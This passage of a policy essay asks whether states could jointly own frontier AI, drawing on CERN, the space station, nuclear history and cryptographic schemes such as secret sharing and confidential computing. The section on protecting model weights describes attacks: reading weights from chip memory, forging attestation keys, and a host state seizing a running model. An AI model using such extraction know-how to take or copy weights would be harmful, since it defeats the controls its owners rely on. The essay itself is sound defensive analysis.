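The most useful new evidence would come from military archives. If French planners lowered their estimate of the German threat after 1952 and cited the High Authority's inspectors or investment reports, the pool deserves some credit. It deserves much less if they had already lowered the estimate by 1950 or cited American troops instead. Researchers could also check whether French officials relaxed sooner about steel than about industries outside the pool, such as chemicals and aircraft. American protection covered all of these industries equally, so a difference would be hard to explain without the pool.

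Rivals with no common protector would make a better test, but they have rarely shared anything so sensitive. Argentina and Brazil came close in 1991, when they created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear materials. Each had been developing enrichment or reprocessing technology outside full international inspection. They shared inspectors but not ownership of their plants. Their relations had been improving since they settled a dispute over river dams in 1979, so they had begun to trust each other before they agreed to share. Testing whether pooling can produce that trust would require a pool whose members signed while they still expected to fight each other, and none of these seven qualifies.

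## Does shared ownership reduce prestige or move it elsewhere?

Monnet expected the coal and steel pool to remove both the "malign prestige" and the menace of the two materials. Later shared projects suggest that prestige usually survives pooling but goes to different people. The physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station both brought their members prestige, and in each case a powerful outsider set out to build its own machine.

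### How a technology gives a country standing

O'Neill (2006), in *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige*, writes that a country has prestige when the other members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, which makes it seem powerful among them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* distinguishes prestige from reputation. A country has a reputation if the others think it is accomplished, but it has prestige only if each of them also thinks the rest agree.

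Suppose ten governments have to choose between an American and a Chinese technical standard, and each mainly wants to be on the winning side. All ten may think the American engineers are better, but if none knows what the others think, the Chinese standard could still win. A televised moon landing would help the Americans because every government would see it and know that the others had seen it too.

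A technology tends to produce this kind of shared belief if it is costly, rare and easy to see. It also helps if success is easy to tell from failure, as it is with a nuclear test but not with a literacy rate that rises slowly over decades. The Institute for Advanced Study essay draws on a search of historical studies in which countries gained prestige from aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners and space programmes. Being first or biggest also counts, as with the largest collider or the tallest building. Governments spend a lot on such things even when the practical benefits are small.

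Frontier AI is costly and rare, but the line between countries that have it and those that don't is blurred. Developers release new models every few weeks, and different tests rank different models first. A joint project could make the distinction clearer, because a country is either a member or not. Membership might therefore become a new source of prestige, as it is in an exclusive club.

### Three reasons to build a bomb

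In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compares three explanations. In his security model, governments build the bomb because they face a military threat they cannot meet another way. In the domestic politics model, scientists, officers and politicians push for it because it helps their budgets or careers. In the norms model, leaders want it because they believe a modern or important country should have one, which Sagan compares to having a flag, a national airline or an Olympic team.

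Pooling would affect these motives differently. A reliable shared deterrent might satisfy a government that fears attack, and a well-funded joint laboratory might satisfy its scientists. A leader who wants the weapon as a national symbol would find either harder to accept.

India shows how hard it is to tell the motives apart. It did not test a bomb until May 1974, though China had tested one in 1964. The prime minister, Indira Gandhi, made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Her defence minister reportedly heard about the test ten days beforehand and her foreign minister 48 hours beforehand, which would be odd if the main purpose was military. India was in recession and her government was very unpopular. In a poll that June, 91% of literate adults knew about the test, and 90% of those said they were personally proud of it. Her support rose by a third within a month,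 though the pollsters also attributed some of the rise to her crackdown on a railway strike. Sagan accepts that there is no firm evidence of her motives.

Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, replies that fears about security shape both domestic politics and norms, so Sagan's models based on those two factors cannot replace his security model. On this view, Indians may have been proud of the bomb partly because they had dangerous neighbours. If Farago is right, a pool that removed the fear might eventually remove much of the prestige too, which is close to what Monnet expected.

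### A Union Jack on the bomb

After the McMahon Act of August 1946 cut Britain off from American nuclear technology, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin reportedly insisted that Britain have its own bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

The evidence for the remark is a 1982 television interview with Michael Perrin, a former atomic energy official. The British Academy's *Chronology* dates the remark to a meeting on 25 October 1946, at which two economic ministers said that Britain could not afford £30–40 million for an enrichment plant. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, links the remark to the decision of 8 January 1947 to develop the bomb, and adds that the formal minutes of the January meeting give Bevin's views in more measured language.

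Britain also had strong military reasons to build its own bomb. The United States would not share its bombs, NATO was more than two years away, and ministers knew that the Soviet Union was interested in atomic weapons. The British Academy finds almost no sign in the official record of a belief that a great historic nation should never ultimately trust anyone else. Bevin's wish for a British flag on the bomb was probably a secondary motive, although prestige still mattered decades later. In 1978 Prime Minister James Callaghan told colleagues that giving up nuclear status would be "a momentous step in British history".

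In 1964, Harold Wilson's government proposed putting Britain's Polaris submarines into an Atlantic Nuclear Force with some American ones. But ministers also decided that Britain needed at least three submarines in case NATO broke up, so they wanted to be able to leave the pool with a working deterrent. The force never came into being. Britain later assigned its submarines to NATO, but no commander could fire without the prime minister's permission. The government could therefore present the same submarines as both a contribution to the alliance and a British deterrent.

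### French reactors and French greatness

Prestige is a more plausible explanation for the French bomb. Sagan points out that France began secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the 1956 Suez crisis that many people cite as the reason. Several other European countries had the necessary skills and faced a similar Soviet threat, but did not build nuclear weapons. The comparison is imperfect because West Germany had promised not to make them, but it still includes Italy, Sweden and others. De Gaulle told a strategist who had sent him a book on nuclear doctrine that the only important question was whether France would remain France.

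In *The Radiance of France*, the historian Gabrielle Hecht asks how technological skill and national glory became almost the same thing in France. According to Hunt's (2012) review, she treats the choice of reactor as part of a struggle over what it meant to be French after the war. The French atomic energy commission favoured a gas-graphite reactor, which it called the French type, over American and Canadian designs. This reactor was also good at making plutonium for bombs, so prestige and military usefulness supported each other, as they had for steel.

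The national electricity company cared more about cheap power, and France eventually switched to a design associated with the United States. Commercial pressure had reduced the prestige of the French type without any treaty. Yet France went on to get a larger share of its electricity from nuclear power than any other country, and Hunt describes its power stations as symbols of modern France. A country can apparently take pride in a technology it runs but did not invent. Governments that put a national name on an adapted foreign AI model may be hoping for the same.

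### How a treaty changed what earned respect

Governments have also changed what counts as prestigious without owning anything together. Sagan argues that countries in the 1960s gained prestige by joining the "nuclear club", but that by the 1990s they gained it by belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nuclear tests, once a sign of greatness, had begun to look irresponsible.

His main example is Ukraine, which had more than 4,000 nuclear weapons on its soil when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Its parliament had already voted 355 to 4 to promise to be a non-nuclear state, largely to strengthen its claim to independence. Public support for keeping the weapons rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993, but Ukraine joined the treaty in 1994 and had given up all the weapons by June 1996.

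Respectability was only part of Ukraine's reason, since it also received money and security assurances, and Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Russia's later invasions have made the decision look much less wise. The treaty did little to embarrass countries that already had the bomb. Britain and France kept most of their weapons after the Cold War, partly for international status, according to the Institute for Advanced Study. A ban may therefore reduce the prestige of getting a technology more than the prestige of already having it.

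### CERN and the credit for discoveries

Twelve European governments founded CERN in the early 1950s to do nuclear research that none of them could afford alone. The Science Business opinion article *The European Commission is playing with words* says they also wanted Europe to be independent and to match the United States and the Soviet Union, so prestige was one of their aims from the start.

Shared ownership of CERN brought prestige to Europe as a whole. In 1983 CERN discovered the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, and *The New York Times* headlined an editorial "Europe 3, U.S. Not Even Z-Zero". *Towards the European strategy for particle physics*, a briefing book from 2006, credits CERN with making Europe a world leader in the subject and notes the contribution of the smaller countries. Portugal, which could never have built such a laboratory alone, can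 say it is part of one. Individual countries still get some credit of their own, for instance when one of their citizens wins a Nobel Prize for work done at CERN.

American physicists responded to CERN's success by asking for a bigger machine. The United States began building the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, with a tunnel planned to be about three times as long as CERN's largest. Congress cancelled the project in 1993 after about $2 billion had been spent, and the United States later contributed to CERN's next collider. Supporters of the Texas machine had scientific reasons for building it, but they also talked openly about American leadership. A pool can therefore increase prestige competition with outsiders while reducing it among members.

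CERN's members did not entirely stop competing with one another. In the 1960s several of them wanted to host its next accelerator, and the quarrel ended only when CERN decided to build it next to the existing one near Geneva. West Germany also kept a national accelerator laboratory in Hamburg.

CERN's physics never had the military importance of nuclear weapons. Its convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results, so no member could use what it learned there to threaten another. Britain and France developed nuclear weapons outside CERN, testing their first bombs in 1952 and 1960. Membership gave them a share in a great laboratory, but it did not persuade either to give up nuclear weapons, the national symbol that mattered more to them. A joint laboratory that built frontier AI would be harder to run under such rules, because its most impressive product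 might also be a weapon.

### A space station with many flags

The International Space Station is a better test of sharing between rivals. President Reagan proposed an American-led station in 1984, with Europe, Japan and Canada as partners, partly to compete with the Soviet Union. After the Cold War, the United States invited Russia to join, both to gain from its experience and to keep Russian rocket engineers from working for hostile governments. Astronauts and cosmonauts have lived on the station together since November 2000.

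Each partner in the International Space Station can point to a part of its own. Japan has the Kibo laboratory and Europe has Columbus. Canada built the robotic arm and put it on its five-dollar note. The Russian part raises the station's orbit, and the American part supplies most of the electricity, so neither country can easily run the station alone.

This arrangement greatly helped cooperation in orbit but did little to improve relations on the ground. American astronauts depended on Russian rockets to reach the station from 2011 to 2020. When Washington imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Dmitry Rogozin, a Russian deputy prime minister, suggested that the Americans get there by trampoline. In July 2022 Russia's space agency published photographs of cosmonauts on the station holding the flags of two occupied Ukrainian regions, and NASA publicly rebuked the agency. The crews kept working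 together throughout. Shared ownership survived a major war in Europe, but it did not stop Russia from using the station for national propaganda or announcing plans for a station of its own.

China never became a partner in the International Space Station. It said in 2007 that it hoped to take part, but in 2011 Congress barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission. China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in April 2021 and completed the basic structure the next year.

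China approved a long-term plan for a space station in 1992, almost two decades before the American ban, so exclusion alone does not explain Tiangong. Still, exclusion removed the cheaper option of joining a shared station and made China's achievement more impressive. China can now offer places to other countries, and in 2025 it agreed to train Pakistani astronauts to visit Tiangong.

ITER, the fusion project, includes both China and the United States, but France and Japan still competed for years to host it. When France won in 2005, Japan got the right to nominate the first director-general and a larger share of the jobs than its contribution justified. The members make most of the parts at home, so each can claim some of the work. Research on the machine will probably not begin until 2034, and China is already building a smaller one at Hefei. Its reasons may be commercial, but if the smaller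 machine succeeds first, China will not have to share the credit.

### Where the prestige went

These cases suggest that pooling could affect prestige in three ways. It can destroy prestige, so that nobody gains much by having the technology. It can spread prestige among the members, who then compete less with each other for it. It can also raise the technology's prestige among countries left out, either because they want to join or because matching the members would be a greater achievement.

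| Project | Who gained standing | How outsiders responded | What members kept for themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Europe, its governments and their prize-winning scientists | The United States began a larger collider | Nuclear weapons and some national laboratories |
| Space Station | Every partner, through its own modules and astronauts | China built its own station | Military satellites and most national rockets |
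| ITER | Mainly the host so far | No comparable government project | National fusion programmes |

None of the three projects destroyed the prestige of its technology. Where prestige fell, other causes explain the decline better than sharing does, such as cost for French reactors and changing norms for nuclear tests. Intelsat, the satellite network that the United States shared with its allies, fits the same pattern, since sharing it was a way for the country to gain prestige.

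The cases are a biased sample, however, because governments chose CERN, the Space Station and ITER partly for the prestige they would bring. A pool for something dull, such as waste storage, might have no prestige to share, and little would be written about it.

### What Europe means by a "CERN for AI"

European governments now describe shared projects in the language of national independence. Income Magazine's *Comisia Europeană salută elaborarea primului proiect important de interes european comun* reports that the European Commission welcomed a joint AI project by 19 member states, expecting it to contribute to "European digital sovereignty" and help make the EU a world leader in AI. Pooling for sovereignty could reduce rivalry, since every country could in principle control its own AI. Only one can lead, so pooling for leadership moves the contest from France against Germany to Europe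 against the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues similarly promise members of their proposed partnership both sovereignty and more global influence.

GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to a 2017 speech by the AI researcher Gary Marcus. People have since used it for quite different things. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions a shared source of computing power for any large project, a laboratory for public goods such as medicine, and another for AI safety.

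In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, announced investment in AI, including the planned gigafactories, and said that the EU wanted to "replicate the success of CERN in Geneva". Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reported that Switzerland, which hosts CERN, might not be able to take part. A Commission spokeswoman said that the initiative was normally for EU countries and that the reference to CERN was symbolic. The EU was therefore borrowing CERN's prestige for a project with different members and aims. CERN does fundamental research, whereas the gigafactories are also supposed to help companies make products.

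RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) reviews CERN's history and identifies five concepts of what a CERN for AI might be. To compare their value, it proposes using Porter's five forces, a business strategy method in which a company considers its existing competitors, possible new ones, substitutes for its product, and the bargaining power of its suppliers and customers.

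Most of this carries over to a joint AI laboratory. Nvidia would be a powerful supplier, and a government that disliked the laboratory's model could buy an American one as a substitute. Prestige fits less easily, because a president who wants a national achievement may not see even a better foreign model as a substitute, whereas a ministry that only wants to translate documents can choose whichever model is cheaper. An assessment that left out prestige would underestimate how much governments will spend to duplicate each other's work.

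### Signs to look for

Europe will soon have a suitable test of whether shared ownership reduces prestige or moves it elsewhere. On 2 December 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched a joint non-profit AI laboratory to reduce their reliance on American and Chinese providers. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to start work in the second quarter of 2027.

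According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a public consortium of the participating states will own the laboratory. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The seven governments are considering adding 100 million hours of chip time a year, equal to about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is less than half the number planned for Japan's Noetra project. The laboratory may do excellent research on this budget, but its members would probably have to seek a top ranking elsewhere.

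The clearest sign that prestige has stayed national would be members starting duplicate projects after they join. Suppose a government could get a public-service chatbot from the joint laboratory for €50 million, but spends €300 million on a national one that does the same job no better. Prestige could explain the extra €250 million, but so could security, jobs or the national language, so researchers would have to check whether the national system protects data or handles the language better. Projects that began before the pool, such as Mistral's models in France, should not count.

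Arguments over location and names would also help show how much prestige matters. The founding document does not say which countries will provide the chips or how they will divide the computing hours. Prestige may not matter much if governments mainly argue about electricity prices and security, but it probably does if they offer to pay more than the work is worth to host the headquarters.

Researchers could measure public pride by showing the same model to two randomly chosen groups of French people, telling one that French engineers built it and the other that seven countries built it together. If both groups were equally proud, a joint laboratory could replace a national one as a source of prestige. If the second group were only half as proud, politicians would have a strong reason to keep a national project. Repeating the survey after a few years would show whether people had grown attached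 to the joint laboratory.

The consortium is supposed to be open to more states, so countries that admire it can apply. If Britain or Switzerland were refused membership and soon afterwards announced a larger laboratory of its own, that would suggest that the pool had raised the prestige of having a laboratory. Researchers would need to check when the planning began, because a rival project can be much older than the exclusion that seems to explain it, as happened with Tiangong.

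## Can states jointly hold model weights and computing power?

States can jointly hold chips and data centres for years, as they have held uranium plants, because each member can keep its share on its own soil. They can also lock a stored model so that no member can open it alone. But the government that controls the building where the model runs may be able to extract a complete copy, which its partners cannot take back.

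| What a departing member keeps | What its partners lose | How soon it could matter in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Steel mills on its soil | Their output | After arms factories have used the steel |
| A uranium enrichment plant on its soil | The plant | A year or more, by the American estimate of 1946 |
| AI chips on its soil | The chips | As soon as there is a model to run on them |
| A copy of unlocked weights | Only their exclusive hold on the model | The same day, if it has chips |
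| Training methods | Only their secrecy | After its next training run |
| Its own staff | Their labour | Once they have a laboratory to work in |

### Splitting a key among nine governments

Under Forethought's proposal, six of the project's nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum version of the proposal, MacAskill suggests enforcing this with secret sharing, which splits a key so that a set number of holders must combine their pieces to use it.

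The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in *How to Share a Secret* in 1979. He began with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their documents in a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Nine governments that required any six to be present would need 126 locks, with 56 keys for each government, so splitting a number is much easier than using padlocks.

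Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Someone draws a straight line that starts at height 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and gives the governments its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point alone is useless, because lines from every possible starting height run through it. For six governments out of nine, the line becomes a curve:

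q(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here a₀ is the key and the other five numbers are random. Six points determine the curve, while five leave every possible key equally likely. (To make this exactly true, Shamir used whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around at twelve.)

Any four founders could therefore keep the model locked, and the project could survive the loss of three pieces. If a member left, the others could issue themselves new pieces of the same key and destroy their old ones, so that the leaver's piece could no longer be combined with theirs. Secret sharing already has serious uses. *Secret Sharing*, a textbook chapter, notes that after a disaster, any five of seven key-holders can restore the root key that secures the internet's domain name system.

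With equal pieces, however, six allies could unlock the model without the United States, even though under Forethought's plan all eight together could not outvote it on a major decision. Shamir's method can reflect this difference in voting power because an important member can hold several pieces. If the United States held four of twelve pieces, each ally held one, and nine were required, the United States would need five allies to unlock the model, and the eight allies would be one piece short without it. But if the United States then seized a running copy of the model, the allies could not unlock their own. Equal pieces would protect them better against this, which may be why the United States would refuse such an arrangement.

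### Keeping the host out of its own machine

Secret sharing protects a model only while it is stored. In one of Shamir's examples, a company's cheque-signing device briefly rebuilds the key and then destroys it. A popular AI model, however, has to stay decrypted for months while it answers questions. The people who train the model also have its weights before anyone encrypts them.

On an ordinary server, the weights of a running model lie unencrypted in memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that anyone who controls the operating system or has access to the hardware can read them. They tested confidential computing, which aims to prevent this. The processor encrypts part of its memory with keys that the machine's operator never has, and it detects tampering. In a step called attestation, it also signs a report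 on the software it has loaded, so that someone elsewhere can check what is running.

The founders could combine attestation with secret sharing. The host would start a machine, and its chips would send their signed reports to all nine governments. If at least six governments were satisfied that the machine was running the agreed software, those governments would each send their piece of the key into its protected memory. The software would rebuild the key there and unlock the weights, but would not allow them to be copied out.

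The slowdown from protection would be tolerable. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, ran the same models with and without protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips. Protection slowed the running of well-configured models by about 1–3% and slowed training by 10–13%. Badly configured software slowed by 30–40%. However, they did not measure traffic between machines, and a frontier training run needs thousands of machines.

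Asad and Grunseid also take the security for granted, describing the weights as protected in the AI chip's memory. A cloud customer mostly wants protection from a dishonest employee or another customer, but a joint AI project would need protection from a government with its own laboratories and as much time as it liked. *CloakLM* (2026) warns that someone who probes the hardware can still read the weights unencrypted in the chip's memory, even with confidential computing switched on, and proposes scrambling their layout as a further defence. Researchers have also extracted the secret keys that server processors use to sign their reports, and used them to make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one.

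A host that could put pressure on the manufacturer might not need to probe the hardware. Attestation proves only that Intel or Nvidia vouches for the chip, and both are American companies. The other eight founders would have to trust that the US government would never order either company to vouch for a false report.

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and officials what AI security most needs. Confidential computing came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights came eighth. They expect the highest level of security, which should withstand the most capable states, to take at least five years. Several of them work for security companies that could profit from the effort, but a government planning a joint project should still take the estimate seriously.

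Governments and developers have tried joint control on a small scale. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by Britain's AI safety institute and Anthropic. They put a model and a set of biology questions into a secure enclave, which hid the weights from the institute and the questions from Anthropic. The test ran in under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, a 2019 model that anyone can download, so its weights did not need protecting.

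### Never putting the whole model in one place

A joint project could also divide a model among countries so that there is no complete copy to steal. An AI model is a stack of layers, so each country could hold some of them and pass its results to the country holding the next ones. However, a participant could collect every part by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under different names.

Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, prevent this by continually changing the parts. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. If the partners double the first number and halve the second, they get 12 and 2.5, which still make 30. But a thief who combines the old first part with the new second part gets 15. The real method uses large grids of numbers, called matrices:

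V becomes V × T, and U becomes T⁻¹ × U

V is the last matrix of one part, U is the first matrix of the next, and T is a random matrix that both holders delete after using it. In tests on two models with up to about a billion weights, 10,000 such changes left performance practically the same. A change every 30 seconds slowed answers by 3%. A thief who tried to repair a mismatched set of parts needed at least 60% of the data needed to train the model from scratch.

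These models were small; the largest in Asad and Grunseid's tests had 397 billion weights. Long and colleagues also assume that an attacker controls only a small share of the computers, whereas Forethought would put half the project's computing power in the United States. Suppose the model has ten parts, with ten copies of each on randomly chosen machines. The chance that the United States holds at least one copy of every part is then (1 − 0.5¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 99%.

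A treaty could instead require certain parts of the model to stay outside the United States. Neither the Americans nor their allies could then run it alone, much as neither Russia nor the United States can easily run the International Space Station alone. A host that seized the part on its territory would have to retrain the rest. But either side could also withhold its part, cutting off the other's hospitals and armed forces from the model.

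Another method hides the numbers themselves by splitting them into fragments that mean nothing individually. In *Federated Inference* (2026), several parties compute on these fragments, and the inputs stay secret even if all but one of the parties collude. This works only if everyone follows the procedure, and a government breaking out of a treaty might not. For now, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) treats secure hardware as the only practical way to protect a running language model.

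### Training across the Channel

Britain and France have taken a first step towards training AI across a border. In July 2025 the University of Bristol's *UK-France Summit* announced a partnership between the university's supercomputing centre and GENCI, the French national computing agency. Among other things, the partners planned to assess federated training, in which each site trains its own copy of a model on its own data and shares only the changes to the model's weights. If training raises a weight by 0.2 at one site and 0.4 at the other, both sites apply the average increase of 0.3.

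The UK-French partnership plans to assess federated training, a way for countries to train AI together without sending sensitive data abroad. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, overstates this by presenting the partnership as proof that the method works. In May 2026 the UK government committed £894,000 to the partnership, about a thousandth of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading training run of 2026 to cost. Its announcement, *Millions to benefit from Sci Tech deal between UK and France*, promises researchers access to powerful computers but does not mention federated training.

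Ordinary federated training keeps each country's data at home but leaves every site with the complete model. This would suit two friendly governments that want to protect their patients' records, but even if it worked well, it would not help governments that fear one of them will leave with the weights.

### What an equal split of compute would cost

Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to split inference compute roughly equally, as well as sharing a model. By Epoch AI's count of May 2025, the United States had about 75% of the world's AI compute and China 15%. If both had identical weights and used all their compute for inference:

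American copies ÷ Chinese copies = 75 ÷ 15 = 5

To run equal numbers of copies of a model, the United States and China would each need 45% of the world's compute, half of their joint 90%. The United States would have to give up 40% of its compute, falling from 75% of the world total to 45%, and China's share would triple from 15%. Stanford HAI puts the world total at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100 chips, so the transfer would be roughly 5 million chips. The newer estimate gives the United States 72% and China 10%. On those figures, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China and would have to give up 31 percentage points to equalize.

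How much a fivefold advantage matters depends on the task. Suppose each copy of a model has a 1% chance per day of finding a particular flaw in an enemy's software. A hundred copies would have a 63% chance of finding it that day, and five hundred would have a 99% chance, which is better but not five times better. If the two countries are defending thousands of separate networks or testing thousands of new materials, five times as many copies could do nearly five times as much work. Sharing the model therefore does most to equalise power in contests that a single discovery can decide.

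A single transfer would not keep the United States and China equal for long, so the agreement would have to divide new chips as well as old ones. Stanford HAI reports that world AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If today's total is 100, each country starts with 45 after the split. If new chips then go to the two countries in the same proportions as before the split, the United States will have about 218 after one year and China about 80. After two years, the United States will have four times as much as China.

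China could not easily make up the difference itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Equality would therefore depend on the United States making or allowing new deliveries every year, which it could stop at any time.

Washington might prefer to give Chinese users half the computing time on machines that stay in Texas or Virginia, instead of sending chips to China. The United States would find this attractive because it is easier to reverse than a transfer of chips, which also makes it unattractive to China. The American companies that own most of the chips would also want compensation.

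The proposals for middle powers avoid a dispute over how to divide chips, because the partners would share only the cost of training and each would pay for its own inference. Each country's inference capacity would then depend on its own budget, so the arrangement suits partners who care more about having a model than about having equal capacity to run it.

### Who can switch it off

Forethought's plan does not settle whether one founder could use its kill switch alone. A switch that any founder can press gives the best protection against a seizure, but it also lets one nervous founder shut the project down needlessly. If each of the nine founders had a 2% chance per year of pressing it without good reason, independently of the others, the chance of at least one needless shutdown would be 17% a year. If three had to agree, the chance would be less than 0.1%. After a real seizure, at least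 three of the other eight governments would probably be willing to press it.

A host could defeat a simple kill switch by cutting the cable that carries the shutdown signal. Chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission, as in Bostrom's proposal for regular signals, would be harder to defeat, because cutting the cable would stop them too. The host would still have the hardware and could try to replace the part that checks for permission. That might take days or months, and the delay could be the switch's main benefit.

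MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept shared kill switches. He mentions a milder version in which each founding state owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The United States could then break the agreement and keep its own chips.

A host that seized half the project's compute could run half as many copies of the model as the whole project had, and would take about twice as long to train the next one. The other eight founders would have the remaining half. If they divided it evenly, each would have an eighth as much as the host, so they would need to keep pooling their compute to match it. The United States would also have many chips outside the project.

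### How long a stolen model stays useful

The danger of breakout depends on how long the host can use the model before the others have something as good:

useful lead = time the others need to match it − time the host needs to use it

Under the 1946 plan for atomic energy, every country with a plant would have needed about a year to make a bomb, so none would have had much of a lead. With AI, suppose the host country seizes the shared model and can run it after one day, while the other members have no usable copy and need 120 days to train an equivalent. The host then has a lead of 119 days. If the others can unlock their own copy in a day, the lead falls to zero. Giving every member a usable copy removes the host's lead, but it also gives them all the model's military power.

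Rapid progress makes a stolen model lose value faster. Open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so a host that stole a model and did nothing more with it might soon have no advantage over anybody. The host's chips would also become a smaller share of the world's compute. At the recent rate of growth, chips that make up 10% today would make up 3% in a year and less than 1% in two.

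But a host that expects its lead to disappear in four months has a reason to use that lead in the first week. It might also be able to keep improving the model. The United States would still have many of the engineers, whereas the Netherlands would probably have a good model that slowly fell behind. Fast progress therefore protects the other members better against a small host than against a large one.

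### Checking what the chips are doing

Partners would also want to know what each country's chips were doing. Inference is harder to check than a large training run, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains. To enforce a limit on how a model is used, inspectors have to monitor every copy, and copies can run at many small sites. If inspectors visited only data centres with more than 1,000 H100-equivalents, a government could spread almost 10,000 across ten sites and avoid inspection.

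*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends keeping the weights at a few sites, perhaps the data centre that trained the model and a handful of others. Another party would have to be able to check the security there, since the people running a site might want to steal the weights themselves. This arrangement would suit a joint project well because foreign staff could watch the doors and network cables, but it would not help once a copy of the weights had got out.

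Spreading data centres among the members would make the weights harder to protect. If nine countries had usable copies, power would be better balanced after a seizure, but inspectors would have to guard sites in all nine, and a thief would have more places to try. Two large sites in rival countries would be easier to watch, but the smaller members would be left with nothing if either host broke out of the agreement.

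### What people take home

Training methods can also leave in a file or in one engineer's memory, and they can greatly reduce the computing power a model needs. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, performed comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer weights, by pruning, removing duplicates and choosing the data carefully. Those tests do not show that the two models are equally useful, but a member that left the pool with only a better way to prepare data could still save a lot of money.

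Secrecy is difficult even inside one country. Gekker and colleagues mention a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including hardware designs and training software. They recommend adapting government background checks for AI laboratories, with questions about foreign contacts and travel. Questions about foreign contacts would be less useful in a joint laboratory, where many of an engineer's colleagues would be foreign. The laboratory could restrict each group to its own part of the work, but would then lose some of the benefit of bringing the groups together.

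Some know-how is harder to steal because nobody has written it down. This tacit knowledge includes an experienced engineer's sense of when a test has gone wrong or which problem to ignore. Britain's atomic programme benefited from such knowledge because British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. One of them, William Penney, led the design of the British bomb after Congress ended the partnership. But the scientists took home only their valuable experience, not the rest of the organisation, and Britain took almost six years from its decision in January 1947 to its first test, about twice as long as the wartime American project. This was partly because it had less money and had to build its own plutonium reactors.

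The Pakistani case is less clear, because Khan took home both Urenco's centrifuge designs and experience working with them. Ding and Dafoe's example of stealth aircraft supports the same conclusion as the British bomb.

Tacit knowledge is probably a weaker barrier in AI, where much of the work is in code and a newcomer can rent standard chips. The four-month lag of open models suggests that strong teams need months rather than years to reproduce what the leaders have done. This lag is only a rough guide, because some teams may have trained their models on the output of the leaders' models instead of discovering the leaders' methods. A country without an experienced team would need longer. If AI agents take over more of a laboratory's research, some of its know-how will move from the staff into the weights, which a departing member can copy.

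### Which assets could stay pooled

Chips are the most promising asset for a lasting pool. Members can count them, place some in each country and keep replacing them on agreed terms, although the pool will always depend on whoever makes the replacements. A locked archive of weights could also last, but a model that nobody runs has little value. Governments can jointly control a working model only until one of them breaks its protection, and methods and staff only until people return to their own countries.

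A convincing test could change that answer for weights. Several countries would have to train and run a frontier-sized model together, with no country ever holding a complete usable copy. They would then hand one site and its machines to a team with a government's resources and the chipmaker's help. If the team could not extract the model after a year, a host that seized a data centre would be in much the same position as one that seized a uranium plant under the 1946 plan, and the other members would have a year's warning.

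## Does a share in the result weaken the incentive to race?

Fairly simple models imply that both sides in an AI race should have less reason to race if the loser gets a share in what the winner builds, as long as the share is large and the winner can't avoid handing it over. The United States and China have not tried this. In September 2026 they agreed to exchange views on AI and to set up a channel for incidents, but this gives neither of them a stake in the other's systems.

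### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

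Suppose each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.5 scores 0.2, so it beats a better team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.8, which scores 0.1. The chance of disaster is then 50%, when it would have been 20% if the better team had won.

Each outcome has a value to each team:

- its own AI works: 1
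- a rival's AI works: 1 − e
- anyone causes a disaster: 0

Here e stands for enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's safe win than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer the disaster.

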